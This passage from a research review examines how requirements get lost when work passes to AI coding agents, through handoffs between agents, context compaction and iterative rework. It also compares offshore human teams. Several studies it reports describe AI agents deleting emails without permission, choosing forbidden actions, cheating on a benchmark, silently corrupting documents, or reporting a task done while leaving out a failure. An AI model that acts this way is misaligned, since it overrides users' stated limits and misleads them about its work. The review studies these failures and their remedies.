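In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking questions helps AI agents repair existing programs. They took 500 reports of real problems in Python projects and had a model write a vague summary of each. Agents worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary after being required to question a simulated user who had the full report. All six models did better with questions than with the summary alone, by up to 74 per cent. With questions, the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with full reports. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

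Asking more questions did not always get more information. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per problem and Qwen 3 Coder about six, but they learned nearly the same amount by the researchers' measure. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. This fits the finding by Trinh and colleagues that an agent noticed far more gaps after exploring. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which file to change, got the answer, and then searched for the file anyway.

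Llama 3.1 asked questions that were too general, such as whether there were any workarounds. DeepSeek-V2 asked for technical details the user did not know. A question that avoids both faults would be "What does the accounts department do about invoices marked 'disputed'?"

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied what makes a question worth asking. They removed different kinds of information from problem reports and measured how this affected an agent's success. Details of what had gone wrong, such as an error message, seemed to matter most, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank the kinds firmly. They also found that users could more often answer questions about things they could see or do. For example, a user can send the error message on the screen but is unlikely to know the order in which the program's internal parts ran.

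That ranking may not apply to the reminders, because a new feature has no error message. The advice about answerable questions probably still applies, since the head of accounts can easily meet a request like "Can you send me last month's reminders?"

The researchers used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model that only writes clarifying questions. They tested it on 250 problems, with the same agent doing the repairs each time.

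| Source of the questions | Average number of questions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| No questions, but the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI solved only three more of the 250 problems than GPT-5, so its main achievement was to do as well with 41 per cent fewer questions. The paper reports that CLARITI reached 88 per cent of the success rate with full reports, but that figure includes problems the agent could solve without asking anything. CLARITI's questions recovered 75 per cent of the loss and GPT-5's recovered 69 per cent, measured in the same way as the *SWE-Clar* results. It is not surprising that recovery was higher than in the Upwork tasks, because an agent repairing an existing program has much more code to learn from.

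### When more questions stop helping

As the agent asked more questions in the CLARITI experiments, its success rate levelled off and users could answer a smaller share of the questions. A version trained without a reward for answerable questions solved only 24.4 per cent of the problems, barely more than with no questions. The researchers think useless exchanges distracted the agent. That may be part of the reason, but its share of answerable questions was only slightly lower than the full version's (34.1 per cent against 37.3 per cent), so something else probably contributed.

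*Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) found a similar limit in code-generation problems. It trained models with different question budgets, and accuracy stopped improving once the budget passed an average of one question per problem. The most successful trained model asked fewer questions than the original model and solved more problems. The models did worse when specifications had several defects, where one question could resolve at most one defect.

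The Upwork jobs were much larger, and the agents stopped asking while many requirements were still hidden. A fixed number of questions is therefore a poor rule. An agent may need one answer to write a ten-line function and dozens to build a billing system for an unfamiliar company.

Too many questions also waste the client's time. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested an agent that turns written briefs into engineering designs. When the agent could ask questions, it corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. The researchers then allowed questions only about items the agent had marked as assumptions. The needless questions stopped, but the agent did not ask about some of the assumptions it had marked, and it lost three correct results.

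An implementation proposal avoids this problem because the client sees every stated assumption, including those the receiver didn't think worth a question. The head of accounts can correct "an invoice is unpaid until someone matches a payment to it" in a few seconds. She is less likely to notice it on line 37 of 60, so the agent still has to judge which assumptions to put first.

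## What happens when work is passed on again or the people change?

Suppose the head of accounts gives an analyst five requirements, and each has a 0.9 probability of surviving a handoff. The chance that all five survive is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If the analyst then hands them to a vendor, and this handoff is as reliable as the first, each has to survive twice, and the chance that all five arrive falls to 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. A third handoff lowers it to 21 per cent.

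This calculation assumes that the losses are independent, but in practice requirements are often lost together. If all five requirements are in one email that the receiver either reads or overlooks, they all survive one handoff 90 per cent of the time and two handoffs 81 per cent of the time.

The calculation also treats the analyst as someone who only passes requirements on. An analyst who knows how accounts departments work may notice that the requirements don't cover disputed invoices and phone to ask. If the analyst recovers half of what the first handoff lost, all five requirements reach the vendor 46 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent without that recovery and 59 per cent with a single handoff. To beat a single handoff, the analyst has to make both steps more reliable, for example by understanding the client's business and knowing what developers tend to misread, so that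 each requirement survives each step with a probability of about 0.95 or more. At 0.97, all five would arrive 74 per cent of the time.

### An office in the middle

*Two-Stage Offshoring* (Holmström Olsson, Ó Conchúir and colleagues, 2008) examines two American companies, which it calls Pennysoft and Semicon. Their Irish offices received software work from the United States and sent some of it on to Asia, mainly India and Malaysia.

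At Pennysoft, a financial services company, requirements usually came from the US, developers worked in both the US and Ireland, and a team in India did most of the testing. On one project, the Americans at first dealt with the Indian team directly, and the company then brought in the Irish office to make communication more efficient. The Irish could talk to India in the morning and to the US in the afternoon. They had also been the offshore team, and thought this made them better at managing one. Individual Irish developers trained individual Indian ones, and one interviewee thought people in India were probably more comfortable phoning Ireland for help than phoning the US.

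The arrangement also caused problems. The same interviewee said that the Irish and Indian teams met regularly but that the three sites never met together. An Irish manager complained that the Indian team had begun to go straight to the customer. The Indian team leader said this manager had told the Americans they could send maintenance work directly to India. The two evidently understood their agreement differently. Holmström Olsson and colleagues suggest that a middle office may be reluctant to share what it knows if it fears being bypassed.

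Semicon, a chip manufacturer, mostly limited contact between sites to managers and divided the work so that its teams had little to discuss. One project manager there saw no need for an office between the Americans and India. About 80 per cent of his communication with India was by email anyway, and he thought the Americans might as well deal with India directly and wait four hours for an answer.

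Most of the 22 interviews were with Irish staff, who had reason to think well of their own role, and the study did not count lost requirements. It does suggest how an intermediary could offset the losses expected from an extra handoff, by being easier to reach and ask questions of, but the Irish offices belonged to the same companies as the people they worked between.

### Longer chains and changing staff

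A vendor may also pass part of a project to another vendor, which is known as re-outsourcing. Maduka Nuwangi, Sedera and colleagues (2014), in *Intra-organizational information asymmetry in offshore ISD outsourcing*, surveyed people on both sides of such arrangements. Those who passed the work on and those who received it differed significantly in their views of how clear the requirements were, how much knowledge of the field they shared and how well they communicated. The survey did not measure how many requirements were lost, but a party that thinks a requirement is clear has little reason to explain it to one that doesn't.

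Requirements also pass through several people inside a single company. *Impact of requirements volatility on software architecture* (Dasanayake, Aaramaa and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 15 people from different teams at a European software company with more than 900 employees. Most teams had no contact with customers and got their requirements from a product owner, who spoke for the customer within the company. Those requirements might already have gone through several other groups. The researchers concluded that each handover could distort the information. Sometimes only the name of a feature reached the team, and nobody knew why the customer wanted it.

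Because so little was written down, the software architects relied on colleagues who knew the background, but those colleagues kept changing. One interviewee was on his third product owner in three years. He said the product owners did not know the product or what the team could build. All the interviewees worked on the side that received the requirements, and no customers took part. The study therefore shows where the developers believed the distortion happened, but it did not trace any requirement from start to finish.

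People can also specialise in linking client and vendor. *Boundary Spanners in Global Partnerships* (Søderberg and Romani, 2017) draws on 22 interviews with managers at a large Indian vendor about their work for a European bank. More than 2,500 of the vendor's employees worked for the bank, about 85 per cent of them offshore. The vendor kept designers near the bank's staff in London because, as one manager put it, "I can't call [Eurobank] every time". The offshore team took its doubts to the designer instead. When work began in a new country, people from both companies met for two or three days and then continued by phone. Some managers also interpreted tone. One told an offshore colleague that a European sounded harsh only because his English was limited.

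These managers did more than carry messages, but they were not neutral. One said he sometimes had to refuse the bank's requests to protect his employer. The bank also held information back. It used several competing vendors, and only it could see the whole development process, so even a skilled intermediary could not pass on everything the offshore team might have needed. The vendor did not let the researchers contact the bank, whose staff might have described the relationship less favourably.

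### Agents that brief other agents

An AI agent can take the analyst's role by splitting up a job and writing instructions for other agents. Developers call such an agent an orchestrator. Cemri and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to classify how these teams of agents fail. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes their collection as more than 1,600 records of runs on seven systems, with 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the number of records at over 200 and reports that 42 per cent of failures concerned specification, 37 per cent misalignment between agents, and 21 per cent the checking of results. These shares make handoffs a plausible place to look for trouble, but they do not measure how often a handoff loses a requirement.

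*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measured one such loss exactly. An orchestrator interviewed a simulated business user and then wrote instructions for a coding agent. The coding agent had access to the project's files but not the interview, and each new set of instructions started a new conversation. On some tasks, the finished program had to read attached documents from a field called "file_data". The orchestrator had access to this name, so the researchers could check whether it passed the name on.

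The orchestrator failed to give the coding agent the field name in 29 of 292 builds, and the resulting programs could not read the attachments. That is 10 per cent of all builds, but 23 per cent of the 126 in which the name mattered. In one case, the orchestrator wrote that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The coding agent guessed three other field names, so its program for reviewing contracts could not read any.

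The loss depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 passed the name on in all 18 of their relevant builds, while GPT-5.5 failed to pass it on in 4 of 18 and GPT-OSS-120B in 8. The researchers also ran Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in harnesses where the agent that read the specification also wrote the code, and none of the resulting programs failed to read the attachments. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the coding agent the specification as a file, so that the name no longer depends on the orchestrator's wording. A file would not have helped with most of the other format errors they examined, because in 19 of those 25 builds the orchestrator had never obtained the information from the user.

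Unlike a field name, which is either there or missing, a rule can be passed on in a weaker form. "Do not send reminders until accounts has approved the list" might become "accounts may want to look at the list". Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this kind of change in invented office tasks. In one task, a reviewing agent correctly found that nobody had approved sending a document outside the company. The approval was described as a formality in the handoff, and the next agent, which could not see the original policy, asked to send the document.

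Handoffs that deferred responsibility for the missing condition weakened or lost that condition in 76.7 per cent of cases, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8 per cent. When the handoff carried the condition over in full, no agent chose a forbidden action. The researchers also repaired 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, by adding that the work must stop, what was missing, who could supply it, and what to do in the meantime. Before the repair, agents recognised the condition in 6.2 per cent of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2 per cent. Afterwards, they recognised it in 99.2 per cent of runs and never chose a forbidden action.

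These rates are much too high to apply to ordinary work, because Sun and colleagues designed the handoffs to make the condition hard to preserve and told the receiving agents that a caveat need not stop them. The repair is more informative, because the same agents behaved correctly once they had the full condition. Telling them to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions to 1.6 per cent, but it did not fix the handoffs. A delegator who looked only at the final action would not have known that the next agent might not receive the full condition.

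### Summaries of summaries

A single agent also hands work to itself when compaction replaces its conversation with a summary. In *RECAP* (2026), the compaction instruction is to write "a handoff summary for another agent".

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) counted what such summaries left out. The agents in the study had to rebuild existing programs without copying the original, using the internet, or basing their version on the original's code. These three rules appeared only in the first message. The instruction for each summary was to include any constraints that should persist.

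| Summary | Average number of the three rules missing |
|---|---|
| First | 0.92 |
| Tenth | 1.93 |
| Fifteenth | 2.41 |
| Thirtieth | 2.65 |

If every summary had dropped each remaining rule as often as the first one did, about 2.9 of the three rules would have been missing by the tenth summary. The losses were therefore not independent. One reason is that the models differed so much. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries lacked an average of 0.51 of the three rules, while GPT-5.3-Codex's lacked 2.73. The later rows also include only the runs with many compactions, so part of the increase may reflect which models produced those runs. The missing rules also did not explain the cheating that the researchers saw, since it began before the first compaction.

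Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them. It lost 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from its own files, but the files don't show what the user told it to leave alone. So if the head of accounts says that disputed invoices get no reminder, that rule is fairly likely to survive, but her instruction not to change the code that records payments is more likely to be lost.

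Losing an instruction of this kind can change what an agent does. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. When a user message told it to continue after compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the compaction summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13, so the lost instruction was not the only cause.

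In Wang and colleagues' larger tests, summaries kept only 17 per cent of such instructions on average, far below the 81 per cent in real sessions. However, these tests mostly used smaller models, often placed a single instruction at the start of a very long conversation, and did not count descriptions of the task itself. Summaries of shorter conversations kept more.

A summary can also add information that was not in the original. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) gives the example of a user who wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The summary recorded the next step as sending the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found. The model that wrote the summary had made up this plan, but the agent could not distinguish it from a fact established by its working environment.

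### Can written memory replace people who stay?

When people left, vendors lost knowledge and clients had to explain the same things again, as happened on the German firm's projects. An agent that starts a new session keeps only what is in its files, but it can read them in seconds. Turnover would hardly matter if those files contained everything a departing developer knew.

Wang and colleagues' remedy can work well for instructions that the user has stated. A small model reads each user message and copies any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the harness adds to the summary. The list kept 90 to 95 per cent of the instructions, depending on the type of conversation. When the agent had to choose between following an instruction and breaking it, it followed the instruction 93 to 96 per cent of the time with the list, but about 54 per cent of the time with the summary alone, which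 is little better than guessing.

Saving the full conversation seems to be less useful than passing on a short list. Salle and colleagues saved the conversation to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. Task scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at reproducing research papers. They did not test whether the file helped agents keep to rules, but an agent has to suspect that something is missing before it will search an archive, whereas it receives a short list either way.

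Each of these experiments covered a single job or conversation, and none followed an agent through months of separate sessions on the same system. In that time, somebody would also have to delete rules that no longer applied, such as the five-day deadline.

Written memory can stop an agent from forgetting the dispute rule. But even with a perfect list, the agent would be like a new developer with very good notes, and would lack the unwritten knowledge of someone who has spent a year on the billing system.

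## Does fast, cheap rework make early requirements matter less?

Suppose the head of accounts types her one sentence about overdue invoices and goes to a meeting. When she comes back, the agent has built the reminders. She runs them on last month's invoices, sees a disputed one on the list, and types "leave out disputed invoices". Twenty minutes later she has a new version. She has not filled in a template or read a plan, and the mistake has taken a few minutes of her time and cost perhaps a few dollars.

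If this is how people work with agents, much of the offshore evidence may not apply to them. Offshore clients had reason to get their requirements right at the start, because a vendor could spend weeks building the wrong thing and more weeks changing it. An agent's user could look at each version and say what is wrong with it. Whether that is enough depends on how many of the offshore problems came from slow work, and on whether agents produce the right software when people correct them along the way.

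### What slowness cost human teams

*An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) measured the delay in two departments of Lucent. The first wrote software for switching phone calls and had developers in Britain, Germany and India. The second wrote network monitoring software in the United States and Ireland. Both logged every change to their code, so the researchers could time each of about 7,200 changes from its first edit to its last.

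In the first department, changes made at one site took an average of 5 days, and changes that involved several sites took 12.7. In the second, the averages were 7 and 18 days.

Distance seemed to slow the work only indirectly, because cross-site changes involved more people and changes with more people took longer. Once Herbsleb and Mockus controlled for the number of people and for the size and spread of each change, working across sites had no significant effect on how long a change took. Cross-site changes were not larger and did not touch more parts of the program. The researchers suggest that developers who could not find the right expert at another site brought in several people who each knew part of the answer, but they did not test this.

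An agent mostly avoids this kind of delay, since a job may involve only the agent and its user. But a change made in an afternoon can still miss what the customer wanted, just as one that takes 18 days can match it exactly.

The researchers also surveyed the first department. People there waited an average of 2.4 days for information or a decision from another site, compared with 0.9 days when it came from their own. Yet they did not report significantly more disagreement about priorities with distant colleagues, or less clarity about who was to do what. These were their impressions, and someone who has misunderstood a task may think it is clear. The timings also left out the work of understanding a request before the first edit. Herbsleb and Mockus add that outsourcing to a separate company might give different results.

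A later team seems to have avoided the delay without moving closer together. *Communication in Software Engineering Teams* (Nguyen, 2009) studied 151 people at IBM, at 16 sites in Canada, the United States and Europe. They discussed their work in comments on a shared list of tasks, and distance did not slow their communication in the way earlier studies had reported. Nguyen credits a process designed for distributed development and a tool that put the discussion next to the work. The study measured how quickly people responded, so it doesn't show whether they understood each other better.

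### Short iterations with a distant team

Human teams can also shorten the wait for corrections by using agile development, in which they build software in short iterations, often two weeks long, and show the client a working version after each. The head of accounts would then see a reminder for a disputed invoice after two weeks instead of at the end of the project.

Judging by Lucent's figures, distance could weaken this remedy. A cross-site change that took 12.7 days would use up nearly all of a two-week iteration, and one that took 18 days would not fit. The client might have to wait another iteration or two to see the correction.

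Neither Vidolov and Kelly nor Dibbern and colleagues compared short iterations with long ones in the offshore projects they followed closely, so their work cannot show how many requirements short iterations would keep from being lost. At the vendor in Pakistan that Hussain and colleagues studied, changes came every two or three days, faster than most agile teams work, and testers lost track of them. Frequent correction can therefore leave the written requirements out of date unless somebody keeps updating them.

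### Requirements that arrive in pieces

A person who corrects an agent as it works gives it the requirements in pieces. Language models used to handle this badly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on tasks such as writing a short program or a database query. They split each instruction into separate facts, and a simulated user revealed at most one fact per message. The models scored 39 per cent lower on average than when they got the whole instruction at once. When they got the same facts in a single list, they scored only about 5 per cent lower, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

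The models tended to guess at missing details, write a complete answer too early, and then rely on it too heavily when new facts arrived. In the billing example, an agent that had first designed the system to send one email per invoice might keep patching that design after learning about the customer with eleven branches.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested newer ones with simulated users who added details, changed their minds and switched between related tasks. By the last message, the model always had the complete, final request. GPT 5.5's score on school maths problems fell from 99 to 80.5 per cent, but its score on repairs to real programs fell only from 86 to 80 per cent, a difference of three tasks out of 50.

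On the maths problems, GPT 5.5 lost 3 points from late details alone, 2 from changed details and 11.5 from switching tasks, so late requirements were a fairly small part of the problem. According to *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026), real users mix and switch kinds of task in ways that common benchmarks miss, so switching may matter in practice.

Bigger programming jobs gave worse results. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, adapted 75 tasks so that a simulated user began with a vague request, looked through the agent's files, and brought up further requirements step by step. The results for the two best models were as follows:

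| Model | Solved with full instructions | Solved with gradual feedback | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09, rising to $11.80 |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78, rising to $9.84 |

Both models eventually addressed more than 90 per cent of the goals on average, so they usually found out what the user wanted. The researchers classified the problems in 287 failed runs across all the models. About a third were requirements that the user had given in earlier feedback but the agent never built, and another third were programming mistakes.

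Gradual feedback does not explain the whole drop. The researchers also tried a plainer simulated user that gave more of the requirements at once. Both models then solved 29.3 per cent of the tasks, still far below their results with full instructions. Some details may have been lost when the simulated user restated the instructions. About 12 per cent of the problems in the failed runs were requirements the user never passed on.

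### A user who knows what still fails

The best evidence for relying on rework comes from *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which tested eleven agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks in existing programs. A simulated user described the problem, sometimes vaguely or with a wrong idea of the cause, and responded to each attempt with further guidance. The table shows the share of tasks that four of the agents solved within one, two, four and eight turns.

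| Agent | 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 70.8% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 80.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.1% | 27.8% | 44.4% | 56.9% |

The one-turn figures are low partly because in 22 of the tasks the user didn't mention a second bug until later. Even so, most of these agents recovered well from a poor start.

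A clearer user made surprisingly little difference. On the 50 tasks with a single bug, GPT-6-Astra needed an average of 2.54 turns when the user was always precise and right about the cause, and 2.92 when the user behaved more like the developers in real sessions. Kimi-K3 did slightly worse with the clearer user. If these results held for the billing system, spending an hour on a better first request might save the head of accounts less than one round of correction.

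Feedback may have worked so much better here than in *SWE-INTERACT* because the agents were newer and the jobs were probably smaller. Another possible reason is that the researchers in *UserSWE* ran tests after every turn and the simulated user saw the results before choosing what to say next, while the simulated user in *SWE-INTERACT* could read the agent's files but could not run the program.

The head of accounts is somewhere between the two. She can run the reminders and look at the list, but nobody tells her which rules the program still breaks, so she would have to notice each one herself, including those she has never thought of as rules.

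In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use by rebuilding 109 tasks from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. A simulated user gave feedback like the original developer's when the agent's work called for it. Pass rates ranged from 63 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, with the equivalent of about 1.4 corrections per run, to 40 per cent for MiniMax-2.7, with about 2.2.

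Stronger models therefore needed less correction and still produced better software. Tasks took 11 to 39 minutes on average, depending on the model, so the quick turnaround in the billing example is realistic. But the researchers did not run the tasks with all the requirements stated at the start, so the results don't show whether the users would have done better by writing more at first.

### Using the first version to write the specification

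Because an agent works quickly, the delegator can throw away the first version, which was practical for few offshore clients. She can have the agent build something, see which requirements she forgot to state, write them down, and have a new session start over from the complete list.

Laban and colleagues' results support this approach, though with old models. On four kinds of task, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 per cent when it received the facts one at a time, 76.6 per cent when they were then all repeated at the end of the conversation, and 90.9 per cent when it received the full list at the start of a new conversation. With the newer GPT 5.5, Tack and colleagues found that restating the user's current request at every turn raised the score from 65 to 75 per cent on database queries where the user had switched tasks. A complete request in a single message scored 80 per cent.

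The user doesn't have to do all the rewriting. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) proposes using a second model to turn ambiguous messages into explicit instructions, much as an analyst does for a vendor's developers. Training may also reduce the need for rewriting. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training models on their own single-turn behaviour can largely close the performance gap that incomplete requests cause.

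For now, fast rework seems to change when the head of accounts should write down her requirements more than whether she should. She no longer has to think of the eleven branches before work starts. But once she has seen the builders' merchants receive eleven emails, she should add the rule to the specification, because the agent can easily lose a correction typed into a long conversation.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

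Rework begins only when someone notices a problem. If no customer disputed an invoice last month, the first test won't reveal a mistake in how disputes are handled. A customer who paid without giving an invoice number will look just like one who hasn't paid, unless somebody checks the list of unmatched payments.

Further rounds can also damage work that was already right. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, even the best models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted an average of 25 per cent of the content. The errors were sparse but severe, and the models introduced them silently. A user who checked only the part she had just asked the model to change would have missed many of them.

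Code can deteriorate in a similar way. Orlanski tests agents on programs they must extend in stages, and reports that they tend to copy and paste code and miss chances to organise it better. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the core tests at only 53.8 per cent of the stages. Newer models may well do better, but the head of accounts does not read code and would not see such problems building up. Rerunning the tests from earlier versions would catch some of the damage, if someone had written a test for the part that broke.

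The agent's report may also leave out what the head of accounts most needs to know. Suppose the agent cannot open the file of unmatched payments, builds the reminders without it, and reports only that they are ready. She has no reason to check that file, so her next correction will be about something else, and the second version will have the same fault as the first.

### The time it takes to check

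A faster agent does not reduce the time its user spends checking each version. If the head of accounts needs half an hour per check, four rounds take two hours of her time, whether the agent builds each version in two minutes or twenty. Staff at the German financial firm had the same problem when they spent far more time than planned looking for errors in their vendors' work.

The simulated users in these experiments checked the agent's work more thoroughly than most people would. When GPT 5.5 played both the user and the agent in *SWE-INTERACT*, they exchanged about 13 messages per task, and the user ran about 120 commands to inspect the agent's files. A real user would probably miss mistakes that the simulated one caught.

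Automated testing saves time but cannot fully replace review. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared test results with the judgement of four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by AI agents without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Most of the changes had already passed the automated tests.

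The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. This figure accounts for their strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted. Some of the agents' changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's standards. A program can pass every test and still break an unwritten standard, much as it can break the rule about disputed invoices.

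METR does not conclude that agents cannot do acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now old. With feedback, agents could probably have fixed many of the faults. But a maintainer would have had to find and explain each fault and then read the next version, and a faster agent does not speed up that work.

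### Actions that cannot be undone

The head of accounts can replace a faulty program in minutes, but she cannot take back the emails it has already sent. If the first version goes live on Monday morning, the largest customer will get a demand for payment, even though it has always paid on the last Friday of the month, and will call the sales director. Ji and colleagues found that agents were almost as likely to act on a vague request when a mistake would be permanent as when it could be undone, so she cannot count on the agent to ask first.

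She can make more of the work reversible by having the program list its reminders for a month without sending them, while a clerk checks each morning's list against the department's own list. The agent can correct the program the same day the clerk finds an error, but the last-Friday arrangement may not show up until the end of the month.
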